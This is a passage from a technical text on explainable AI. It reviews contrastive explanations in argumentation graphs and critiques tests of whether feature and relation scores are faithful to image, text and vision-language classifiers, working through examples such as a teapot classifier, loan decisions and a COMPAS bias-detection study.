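Naudot and colleagues list a consistency principle, under which two sets of arguments whose scores have the same sign must form a union whose score also has that sign. The removal, intrinsic removal and Shapley scores violate it under each of the five rules. Only a gradient-based version satisfies it, because it scores a set by the largest gradient of any member. A user can learn from this score which argument would be best to strengthen, but not how the members combine. Removal is the better choice for someone who wants to know what happens when two arguments are removed together, even though it violates the principle.

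### Why one class and not another

People who ask why a classifier chose "zebra" often want to know why it didn't choose "horse". Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, answer this by subtracting an argument's score for one topic from its score for the other:

score(zebra over horse) = score(zebra) − score(horse)

In their example, stripes and being a herbivore both support "zebra", which reaches 0.875 under DF-QuAD. "Horse" stays at 0.5 because being a herbivore supports it and stripes attack it. With removal scores, stripes get 0.125 − (−0.25) = 0.375 for zebra over horse, while being a herbivore gets 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. Being a herbivore supports both animals, but it raises "horse" more, so it reduces zebra's lead.

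Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is essentially the only way to combine the two scores that meets three conditions. Swapping the classes should reverse the sign. The score for zebra over tiger should equal the score for zebra over horse plus the score for horse over tiger. An argument that doesn't affect the second class should keep its ordinary score for the first.

A contrast can change which arguments look important. In an illustrative graph for choosing a treatment, asthma counts against both antiviral and antibiotic therapy, so its score for the contrast is close to 0. An elevated white blood cell count has little effect on the case for antivirals but strongly favours antibiotics. It therefore has the most negative score of any symptom in the explanation of why the graph recommends antivirals over antibiotics.

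Yin and colleagues also used contrasts to look for a bias they had planted. In COMPAS, a data set of defendants' predicted reoffending risks, they changed the labels of many African-American defendants from low to medium risk or from medium to high. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and described it as an argument graph. For one African-American defendant, the network predicted medium risk, but it predicted low risk when they changed only the defendant's race. Of the eight features, race had the gradient score smallest in magnitude for "medium" (−0.0175) but the largest for "medium over low" (0.276).

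By subtraction, race must have scored about −0.29 for "low" alone, so a reader who also checked that class would have seen the bias without a contrast. Its score for "medium" was probably small because the planted bias moved some people into that class and others out of it.

Across 141 such cases, the average rank of race improved from 5.16 to 2.62. Yin and colleagues had selected only cases in which changing race changed the prediction from medium to low, so race was known to affect the network's prediction in all of them. The result is good evidence that contrasts can reveal such an influence. To find out how often contrasts indicate an influence that does not exist, one would also need cases in which changing race does not change the prediction.

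### What the scores are faithful to

All these scores are computed on an argument graph, so how much they reveal about a classifier depends on how the two are related.

In the fraud case, the graph is the classifier, so deleting an argument and recomputing the strengths tests the system that made the decision. But Chi and colleagues' original version had weights on its edges, and Yin and colleagues replaced its rule with DF-QuAD, which doesn't use edge weights. Yin and colleagues' scores are faithful to this simplified version but may not hold for the original.

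In the COMPAS case, the graph represents an existing neural network classifier. Each unit of the network becomes an argument, and each weighted connection becomes an attack or a support. Yin and colleagues rely on a correspondence between networks and argument graphs that Potyka established in 2021. If that correspondence is exact, the gradient score of race in the graph is also a gradient score for the network, with no approximation error. However, the hidden units don't become readable statements, so most of the graph explains little to a person.

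Bayesian network classifiers are easier to re-describe, because their variables already have names. In *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020) use a classifier that decides whether to play outside. It predicts rain from temperature and air pressure, then predicts the decision from wind, temperature and the predicted rain. They read five links, called influences, directly from this structure, one from each input to the variable it helps predict.

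Each influence then gets a type, such as attack or support, if it meets a logical condition for the given input. For low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the classifier predicts rain, with pressure as a supporter and temperature as an attacker. These labels have a direction but no size, so they aren't contribution scores. We can compute sizes from the classifier's published probabilities. The probability of rain is 0.975 with both observations, 0.51 without the pressure and 0.987 without the temperature. The removal scores are therefore about 0.47 for pressure and −0.01 for temperature.

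Keeping the intermediate variable also prevents a false relation. If we linked every input to every output, we would draw an influence from wind to rain, although wind plays no part in this classifier's prediction of rain. Rago and colleagues call their influences causal only with respect to the classifier. If the training data are biased, the influences reflect that bias.

It is harder to say whether the scores for the film graph are faithful. The graph's final strength is 0.85, and every contribution score is exact for that number. But a language-processing program set the initial strengths so that the result would match the score on Rotten Tomatoes. The graph therefore reproduces the website's score without necessarily showing why the website gave it, and a graph with different arguments could match the same score.

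The evidence is weakest for the language model. Yin and colleagues' prompt specified which arguments should attack or support which, and GPT-3.5 then filled in the text and the confidences, yet they present the graph as a way to reason about what such a model has learned. The score of −0.108 is correct for the attack in the graph, but nothing shows that the model weighs children's maturity when it judges the claim. One could ask the model to rate the claim with and without the maturity argument in the prompt, and check whether its confidence changes as the graph predicts. Even then, the result would show how the model responds to an argument it is given, which may differ from how it reached its original answer.

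## Testing whether feature scores are faithful

A general way to test a score is to change the thing it was given to and see whether the model responds as the score predicts. Running a language model with and without an argument is one example. There are several such tests for features, and a scoring method that passes one may fail another.

The teapot classifier shows how the choice of what to delete can decide which method looks more faithful. The classifier gives its picture a score of 5. Deleting only the handle lowers the score by 3, which equals the handle's removal score, while its Shapley value is 0.33. Deleting the spout, the handle and the relation between them lowers the score by 5, which equals the sum of their Shapley values, while their removal scores add up to 13.

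In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrite eight published tests in a common form. They conclude that the tests all compare an explanation with the model's behaviour but check different interpretations of what the explanation claims. For example, a list of top features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A tester therefore has to decide which claim matters to the user before choosing a test.

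### Randomising the weights

A sensible first check is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, recompute the scores for the same picture, and compare the two sets, for example by rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps in 2018. If a map highlights a teapot's spout and handle just as clearly with random weights, it is probably tracing outlines, because the random network has learned nothing about teapots. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common variant that adds random noise to the network's layers.

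Passing the test shows that the scores depend on what the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly. If we reverse the sign of every score from a method that passes, the reversed scores also pass, even though evidence for a teapot now appears as evidence against it. A partial failure is also hard to interpret. Even a random network may respond more to a sharp edge than to a blank wall, so faithful scores for the trained and random networks could be somewhat similar.

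### Deleting features in order of score

The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring feature with its baseline, then the next highest, and so on, and records the classifier's output after each step. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures the area under the curve of these outputs, where a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring features first, and a higher area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

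The curve depends only on the order of the features. For the teapot, the removal scores (6, 4 and 3) and the Shapley values (3.33, 1.33 and 0.33) both put the spout first, the relation next and the handle last, so they produce the same curve. The test therefore can't show which set has the right sizes.

If the orders differ, the winner can depend on when the tester stops. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan applicant with a short credit history and high use of available credit. Together these add 4 points to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The removal scores are therefore 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Deleting the factors in the order of each method's scores gives these total drops:

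| Factors deleted | Drop, in order of removal score | Drop, in order of Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The removal scores do better after one deletion, and the Shapley values do better after two or three. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. A notice with two reasons chosen this way would list missed payments and inquiries. But an applicant who can correct only one thing would gain most from correcting the credit history or the credit use, neither of which would be on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that removal scores are always better, because when either of two factors is enough on its own to trigger a penalty, both get a removal score of 0.

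Passing the deletion test shows that the top features together matter when the chosen baseline replaces them. A small drop doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, because features that correlate with the deleted ones may compensate for them. *MCIR* (2026) notes that the curves alone can't show whether this has happened. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of methods under deletion and insertion is also highly sensitive to the baseline, so a tester who uses grey patches may recommend a different method from one who uses blur.

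### Keeping only the top features

The sufficiency test replaces everything except the top features with the baseline. If the output stays high, those features are enough to produce it, at least with that baseline, but the classifier may not have needed them. For the review with both "awful" and "terrible", an explanation that lists only "awful" passes the test, even though deleting "awful" doesn't change the output.

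The loan example shows the opposite pattern. Suppose one explanation includes only the short credit history and another includes only the missed payments. Deleting the history lowers the log-odds by 4 and deleting the missed payments lowers them by 3, so the history scores higher on the deletion test. But the history alone adds 0 points, because it has an effect only when credit use is high, while the missed payments alone add 3. The missed payments therefore score higher on the sufficiency test.

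Sun and colleagues found a similar split in language models, where scores for single words did best on deletion and scores for spans did best on sufficiency. Which scores did best also depended on the model. Among single-word scores on deletion, attention weights did best for BERT and Shapley values did best for BART.

### Comparing predicted and observed changes

To test the sizes of the scores, one can delete random sets of features, add up the scores of the deleted features, and compare the sum with the observed drop. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, averages the squared error:

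infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted features' scores − observed drop)²

The general formula also multiplies each score by the amount its feature changed. For the teapot that amount is always 1, because each variable goes from 1 to 0. The average error depends on how many variables the tester deletes at once:

| Variables deleted | Infidelity of removal scores | Infidelity of Shapley values |
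|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 7.1 |
| Two | 16 | 1.8 |
| All three | 64 | 0 |

If all seven possible deletions are equally likely, the average error is 16 for the removal scores and 3.8 for the Shapley values. Any three scores would leave some error, because an additive explanation can't fully capture how the variables' effects combine.

Faithfulness correlation, by Bhatt and colleagues, is the correlation between the predicted and observed drops over random sets of one fixed size. Here both methods get a perfect 1, whether the sets contain one variable or two, because each method's predictions are off by the same amount for every set of a given size. The correlation is still 1 if we subtract 2 from each of the three Shapley values, which wrongly makes the scores of the handle and the relation negative.

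For anyone reading the scores as amounts, low infidelity is therefore stronger evidence of faithfulness than a high correlation. But it applies only to the kinds of change tested. Scores that predict the effect of a little noise may not predict the effect of removing a whole spout.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deletion creates inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. If a grey rectangle covers a teapot's spout, the score for "teapot" may fall because the spout is hidden or because the training images had no such rectangles. In text, deletion can leave a sentence without a verb, as *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) notes. The paper describes a remedy by Kim and colleagues, who fill the gaps with words from a language model. Such models need most of the text to be intact, so this works only for replacing up to about 20% of the words.

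Another remedy is to choose the baseline by experiment. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this for models that read scanned documents. They replaced 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of a document's features with each candidate baseline and chose the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reason that every baseline removes information, so a larger loss probably comes from unnatural inputs. However, this rule also favours baselines that remove too little. A slight blur would hardly reduce accuracy, but it would leave the spout recognisable and so fail to delete it.

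Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The tester deletes the top-scoring features from all training and test pictures, trains a new network on the altered training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. If accuracy falls much further than after random deletions, the deleted features carried information about the class. Unfamiliar grey rectangles can't explain the drop, because the new network was trained on pictures that contain them.

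The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network rather than the one the scores describe. Suppose every teapot has a spout and a lid, and the original classifier uses only the spout. Faithful scores then highlight the spout. Once the spouts are deleted, the new network learns to recognise lids, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful scores fail the test. The deletions can also reveal the class. If only teapots have a spout-shaped grey patch, the new network can recognise them by the patch. ROAR is better suited to finding which features carry information in the data. Testing an explanation of a particular classifier requires running that classifier, even if some of the inputs are odd.

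### Planting a known cause

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that applies unit tests to feature scores, notes that most measures give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because the correct scores are unknown. A tester can instead create a case with a known answer. For example, one could add a small red dot to every teapot in the training pictures, train a classifier, and confirm that it labels a vase with a red dot as a teapot. A faithful method should give the dot a high score. Without the check on the vase, a low score might mean only that the classifier does not use the dot.

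A pass shows that the method can find a cause of this kind in this classifier. It may still miss causes that are spread over the whole picture or that depend on two features together.

Regions marked by people test faithfulness less well than a planted cause does, because a classifier may rely on something outside those regions. Mariotti and colleagues cite a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. An explanation that correctly highlighted the snow would score badly when compared with an outline of the animal.

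Their own test puts the known answer in the input, so it works on classifiers that already exist. They join two or four texts into a mosaic, half from the class being explained and half from other classes, in random order. They use only texts that the classifier labels correctly by themselves. Positive scores should then fall on texts of the target class and negative scores on the others. TextFocus is the share of the total score that lands where it should:

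TextFocus = (positive scores in target texts + negative scores in other texts) / (all scores)

TextFocus first divides each text's total by its word count. Negative scores must be taken as absolute values, which the published formula doesn't make explicit. Suppose the positive and negative scores per word are 0.6 and 0.1 in the target text, and 0.1 and 0.2 in the other text. TextFocus is then (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.8, while random scores give about 0.5.

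Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, using 1,746 mosaics of short film-review excerpts, 7,014 of longer film reviews and 1,202 of tweets that express emotions:

| Method | Review excerpts | Longer reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient × activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

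The average TextFocus of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51 on a network with random weights, so the high score depends on what the network learned and not on the layout of the mosaic.

The gradient's poor result is consistent with Potyka and colleagues' proof that only the gradient predicts small changes correctly. A language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient over all of them. This average describes the effect of raising all the numbers slightly, which has little to do with whether the word is present.

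A method can get a high TextFocus while crediting the wrong words within each text, because shuffling the scores among a text's words would not change the result. Correct scores can also count as errors when a text contains evidence for another class, such as criticism in a favourable review. Mariotti and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### How far the tests agree

Sarpong and Commey summarise an early comparison of faithfulness measures, in which Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlated only weakly with each other, and that the method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another. They advise testers to use several measures and report where these disagree.

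Saifullah and colleagues' results from 2026 are more favourable. They compared 13 scoring methods on four models and eight data sets of documents, including letters, forms and receipts. For each pair of faithfulness measures, they computed the rank correlation between the resulting rankings of methods:

| Measures | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two deletion measures, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a related measure called faithfulness estimation | Strong correlations with each other |
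| Sensitivity-N, another test with random subsets | Moderate correlations with the other measures, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak correlation with faithfulness estimation only |
| Infidelity with random noise, and monotonicity | No correlation with the other measures |

The last row doesn't necessarily show a deep disagreement about faithfulness. Monotonicity gives each explanation either 0 or 1, and most got 0 because a little noise in the curve is enough to make an explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues reasonably consider both measures unsuitable for their setting. On the other measures, many differences between methods weren't statistically significant, so small gaps in rank mean little.

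Strong agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures that agree all replace features with the same baselines and can therefore share the same errors. Saifullah and colleagues also used those baselines to compute the scores. Occlusion, which covers a few neighbouring features at a time and records the drop in output, ranked as the most faithful method overall, but it had an advantage because the deletion tests repeat almost the same operation. Raw attention weights also ranked near the top without using a baseline, so this advantage can't explain the whole ranking.

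Methods that rank high for faithfulness can still give contradictory results about what a model relies on. Raw attention and Integrated Gradients were both among the four most faithful methods on average. But for one model that sorts documents by type, up to 80% of the top features under raw attention came from the image, while most of the top features under Integrated Gradients came from the text. The ranking doesn't show whether this model relies more on the image or the text. One could test this by replacing the whole image or all of the text and seeing which change affects the predictions more.

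### A concept method judged by eye

Methods that score named concepts often get less testing than methods that score words or pixels. One example is *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), which is designed to show which concepts a classifier uses, where they are in the picture, and how much each contributes. It trains an additional network on the classifier's internal activations to imitate CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which lets it link a concept such as "yellow" to a group of channels inside the classifier. To score a concept, it replaces the concept's most important channels one by one with an average value and measures how far the class probability falls. The contribution can be negative if the probability rises.

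Kuroki and Yamasaki measured how accurately CE-FAM locates concepts, using pictures in which people had outlined each concept. For the classifier ResNet50, CE-FAM's top-ranked region matched the outline well enough to count as a hit in 14.9% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the better of two earlier methods. They judged the contributions by eye because they think no ground truth exists for them. They compared these contributions with another method's on a single picture of a tench, a fish.

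A deletion test doesn't need ground truth, and Kuroki and Yamasaki carried out a small one. ResNet50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when they covered the yellow regions, the classifier gave the correct answer. This is good evidence that the score was faithful for that one picture. Repeating the test on a few hundred pictures, and covering random regions of the same size as a control, would show whether the scores are reliable more generally.

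The concept names are probably less reliable than the measured effects. Replacing channels changes the classifier's output by the recorded amount, but the channels linked to "yellow" may also respond to other things, and the low share of hits makes this a serious possibility. A contribution score can therefore be correct for a group of channels without being correct for the concept they are named after.

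### Rubric explanations of essay marks

Explanations by people raise similar questions. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined whether tutors' explanations are connected to the overall scores they give. The study involved no classifier. Ten tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 school essays, marking each essay on ten criteria, such as plot and accuracy, and citing passages as evidence.

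Talsania and colleagues reconstructed a score from the marks and the cited passages, then removed parts of the explanation. Removing the criterion for description, theme depth or characters lowered the score by about 25% on average, while removing the one for the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%. Removing cited passages had little effect. They conclude that the criteria are central to interpreting the score and that the passages may mainly justify it afterwards.

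Much of this result follows from their formula. For each criterion, the formula averages a value over the cited passages, but every passage has the same value, the criterion's mark divided by its maximum. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 and cites three passages, the average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75. If one passage is removed, the average is (0.75 + 0.75)/2, which is still 0.75. It changes only when the last passage is removed, because the criterion then counts as 0. The contrast between the two groups of criteria isn't independent evidence either, because Talsania and colleagues formed the groups from the results of earlier removals of the same kind.

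The tutors' actual marks stayed fixed, and Talsania and colleagues state that their experiments don't show what caused those marks. The total is by definition the sum of the ten criterion marks, but it is unknown whether a tutor reached the total through the criteria or chose the marks to fit an overall impression. One could give similar tutors versions of an essay with and without a cited passage and compare their marks. For an automated essay scorer, the same comparison is an ordinary deletion test that takes two runs of the program.

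## Testing whether relation scores are faithful

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "teapot" if it finds a spout and "vase" if it doesn't. The test collection has 100 teapots and 100 vases without spouts, and in every teapot picture the spout is right of the handle. Two rules might explain the classifier's labels, "has a spout" and "spout right of handle". Both agree with the classifier on all 200 pictures. If we mirror the teapot pictures, the classifier still labels all 100 as teapots. The first rule still agrees on all 200 pictures, but the second agrees only on the 100 vases. The arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the classifier, so a faithful score for this relation is 0, even though the rule based on it agreed with the classifier on every original picture.

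A few exceptions in the collection wouldn't help much. If five of the 100 teapots had faced left from the start, the second rule would still have agreed on 195 of 200 pictures, or 0.975. We have to change the pictures to separate two conditions that almost always occur together.

Mirroring is the simplest such change because it needs no cutting or pasting. If the output stays the same, which side the spout is on doesn't matter. If the output changes, the cause is less clear, because mirroring also reverses lettering and the curve of the spout. Mirroring can't test "above", "near" or "touching", because it leaves them unchanged.

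For some classifiers, we know in advance that a faithful score for certain relations must be zero. Tomczyk and colleagues average the predictions of IsoPartFormer, their part-based classifier, over each picture and its mirror image. The final output is therefore the same for both, so a non-zero score for which side a bird's bill is on couldn't be faithful to it. Developers also train many networks on randomly mirrored pictures, which tends to make the networks' outputs depend less on left and right.

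### Changing only the arrangement

To test an arrangement, we need an edited picture in which both parts are still present:

1. Write down the prediction. A score of +4 for "spout right of handle" predicts that the teapot score will fall by 4 points if the spout moves to the left. The prediction should name the new position, because "left of" and "above" may have different effects.
2. Move the spout to that position, keep both parts whole, and fill the gap with background.
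3. Make a control edit on a second copy. Move the spout equally far, but keep it right of the handle, for example by moving it up.
4. Run the original classifier on both copies and record the class scores.
5. Subtract: effect of the arrangement = f(control edit) − f(arrangement edit).
6. Repeat this for many pictures, compare each effect with its own prediction, and report the spread as well as the average.

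Four invented teapots show the calculation:

| Picture | Predicted effect | Original score | After control edit | After arrangement edit | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

In the third picture, the score fell by 1.0 after the spout changed sides, which is half the predicted effect. The control edit alone lowered it by 0.7, so only 0.3 of the drop is due to the arrangement. Three of the scores are almost right and one is almost entirely wrong. Averaging obscures this difference, because the average effect of 2.8 seems fairly close to the average prediction of 3.4.

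The standard deviation of these effects is about 1.8. With the same spread, the average over 100 pictures would be within about 0.35 points of the true value, at 95% confidence. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies how models that answer questions about pictures represent the positions of objects. It uses a similar number, 100 pairs of pictures per setting, and reports 95% confidence intervals.

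Step 2 keeps both parts because removing them, as CoReX's masking test does, also removes their arrangement. Step 4 uses the original classifier because scores from a second network, like those in VRX's test with the moved wheels, don't measure how the original one responds.

Step 4 also records class scores because a relation can change the score without changing the label. In the formula f = 2s − h + 4shr, the relation adds 4 points but never changes whether the score is above 0.

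### How an edit can mislead

A pasted spout has visible edges, and the classifier may respond to them. The control edit also has edges, so the subtraction removes their effect if they are about equally visible in both copies. But if the spout moves up against a plain wall in one copy and sideways onto a patterned tablecloth in the other, the edge against the tablecloth is probably sharper. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list the block-like edges from shuffling pieces of a picture among the limitations of their tests.

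Moving a part also uncovers some background and hides some, which can change the output of even a classifier that ignores arrangement. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a classifier of this kind built to be easy to explain. BagNet computes the evidence for each class in every small patch of a picture separately, then averages over the patches. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it in front of a greenish background. If we moved the tench's tail so that it covered the fingers, the score for "tench" would fall, but only because the fingers were hidden.

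Moving a part can destroy local features where it meets its neighbours, even if we copy the part pixel by pixel. BagNets, for example, recognise bridegrooms mainly by the transition from suit to neck. If we move the head to the other side of the picture, the head and suit remain but the transition is lost, so the resulting drop in score reflects the loss of a small local feature. For a teapot, the equivalent is the join between spout and body. The control edit should therefore break the same join, for example by moving the spout up. Moving the whole teapot would leave the join intact.

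Moving one part can also change the scores of the others. In the five existing part-based classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested, between 8% and 52% of the evidence credited to a part changed when they removed the other parts. The change in the class score is still a valid measurement, but we can't tell from the part scores how much of it is due to the relation.

Finally, the relation may coincide with a third feature that the classifier uses. Suppose these teapots have a maker's mark on one side only, and it faces the camera whenever the spout is on the right. A classifier that relies on the mark will seem to rely on the arrangement. Mirroring would make this worse, because it also reverses the mark, which may lower the score. Moving only the spout leaves the mark unchanged and correctly gives 0, provided the pasted spout doesn't cover the mark.

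The third feature can also be the spout's position in the frame, which changes when the spout moves to the other side of the handle. To check for this, we can shift the whole teapot left in another copy until the spout reaches the same position. A drop in this copy can't come from the arrangement, which hasn't changed.

### Do image classifiers use arrangement at all?

If a classifier's output does not depend on how features are arranged, every non-zero score for an arrangement is unfaithful. It is therefore useful to check whether arrangement affects the output at all before testing a particular relation.

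BagNets can classify photographs accurately without using the arrangement of large parts. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a BagNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels had the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of images, and one with patches of 33 by 33 pixels did for 87.6%. The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the larger patches show only a small piece of most objects. Within a patch, the network can still use the position of an eye relative to a beak, but it can't relate a bird's head to its tail. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore no evidence that a classifier uses the arrangement of large parts.

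Ordinary networks may still use the arrangement of features, even where they could classify pictures without it. Brendel and Bethge rebuilt photographs with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but scrambles their positions. The accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these pictures much harder to recognise. They also covered patches one at a time and all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the total effect. For VGG-16, the two were closely related when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, which suggests that patches that far apart have few joint effects. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger joint effects. The covering test doesn't measure the use of arrangement, because all the patches stay where they are.

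Later studies cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reported that vision transformers withstand this better than convolutional networks. A transformer receives each patch with a code for its position, and *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) points out that shuffling the patches is equivalent to shuffling the codes. If the squares match the transformer's own patches, no patch contains a seam, so shuffling is a cleaner edit for a transformer than for other networks.

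Burgert and colleagues ran the most informative shuffling test, because they gave the same pictures to people and to 12 networks. They cut 800 photographs from 16 broad categories into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 squares. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after shuffling:

| Who or what classified the pictures | 3 × 3 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
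| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% |

Shuffling nine large squares made little difference to most of the networks. The finer grid had a much larger effect, but its squares are only about 37 pixels wide and cut through wheels and heads, so the losses in the second column partly reflect damaged parts. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so how a network learns can matter as much as its design.

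The networks may be able to use arrangement despite the results in the first column. People certainly notice where the parts of an animal are, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy, because they don't need the arrangement when a whole trunk or wing is visible in one square. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they are probably easier than average to recognise from parts. And because the test counts correct labels, it could miss a large fall in a class score.

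*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which uses pairs of pictures made with an image generator. The two pictures in each pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different orders, showing, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both animals, so recognising the pieces alone isn't enough.

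The scores of 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level. A transformer trained on labelled photographs solved 23.61% of the pairs, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, solved 77.78%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76.35% and 74.96%). ResNet-50 solved 16.67%. Networks trained to prefer shape over texture did little or no better than their ordinary versions, so a network that prefers shape doesn't necessarily use the arrangement of parts.

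Doshi and colleagues also experimented on a middle layer of DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained without labels that solved 61.11% of the pairs. Performance dropped sharply when they let each patch in that layer exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, but barely changed when they allowed only exchanges with more distant patches. This is good evidence that the network compares distant parts of the picture when it recognises these animals.

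The shuffling and anagram results are compatible because shuffling tests whether a network needs the arrangement of parts when the parts already identify the object, while anagrams test whether it can use the arrangement when they don't. A contribution score instead concerns how much the arrangement affected the output for one particular picture. For example, SigLIP could solve most of the anagrams and still recognise a given teapot from its spout alone.

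### Models that answer questions about pictures

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector called a token, and a language model writes an answer from the tokens. The evidence on whether these models use the arrangement of the patches seems contradictory at first.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the image tokens in LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, before passing them to the language model. Accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.74 percentage points. They then retrained the model with fewer tokens, and even with a single token in place of 576, the largest loss was 8.5%. They say the model tends to treat the picture as an unordered bag of tokens, but acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test spatial reasoning very well.

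Cui and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason for the small losses. They trained a simple classifier to predict an object's position from its tokens as they leave the vision encoder, and it was almost always right on new pictures. The tokens therefore contain information about the layout, and shuffling their order doesn't erase it. Background tokens near an object also indicated its position. Moving only the object's own tokens inside the network would therefore leave traces of the old layout, whereas editing the picture avoids this.

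The model may not use the positions even though a simple classifier can find them, so Cui and colleagues also changed the model's internal state. In one experiment, they ran the model on two pictures, each with three coloured squares and its own question. They then copied the state at the last word of the second question into the first run, one layer at a time. Copying from layers 20 to 22 of one model made it switch its answer to the colour of the first picture's square in the position that the second question asked about. Copying from later layers made it name the colour from the second picture. The model apparently computed the position first and then retrieved the colour.

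Five models showed similar behaviour. Strengthening the position signal from the vision encoder corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers about ordinary photographs. This shows that the models use arrangement when a question asks about it, but it doesn't show that they use it to decide whether something is a teapot.

Order in time can matter in the same way as order in space. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of videos of people showing emotions. The F1 scores of specialised video classifiers fell by 15% to 16%, while those of vision-language models hardly changed. The drop suggests that frame order contains useful information, which makes the result for the vision-language models more convincing. A large score for "the smile comes after the frown" would need very strong evidence to be accepted as faithful to these models.

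These findings also suggest a test for explanation methods that score arrangements. One could apply such a method to a BagNet, using pictures whose parts lie on a plain background and farther apart than the patches are wide. The correct score for every arrangement is then essentially 0, so any large score is an error of the method. A method that learns a second network is especially likely to fail, because its edges can pick up regularities in the pictures that the BagNet ignores. A method that always returns 0 would pass, so the test also needs a classifier known to use arrangement, such as one trained on scrambled faces.

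### A checklist for published claims

The table applies seven questions to Doshi and colleagues' claim that some networks recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts.

| Question | Answer for the anagram study |
|---|---|
| Did the test change the relation that the claim is about? | Yes. It changes the arrangement of the 16 pieces, though not of any particular two. |
| Did the parts stay the same? | Yes, according to the definition of the test. A later passage also mentions rotating the pieces, which would alter them. |
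| Did the original model produce the outputs? | Yes, although some networks needed an added layer or text prompts to name the animals. |
| Did a control rule out other effects of the edit? | Largely. BagNets can see the seams but not the whole animal, and they solved only 1.4% to 5.5% of the pairs. |
| Did the observed change match a predicted one? | The study has no scores for single relations, so there was nothing to compare. |
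| Were there enough pictures to trust the result? | For large differences, yes. There are 72 pairs. |
| Do the pictures resemble those the claim will be applied to? | Only partly. They are generated paintings of nine kinds of animal on a grey background. |

The control for seams is a strong point. Guessing would solve about 1.2% of the pairs, and the BagNets did little better. They are also weaker classifiers, which may explain part of their failure, but the most accurate one recognises 61.28% of ImageNet photographs and still solved only four pairs. The generator made both pictures in a pair at once, so neither is a damaged version of the other, which avoids much of the trouble with cutting and pasting.

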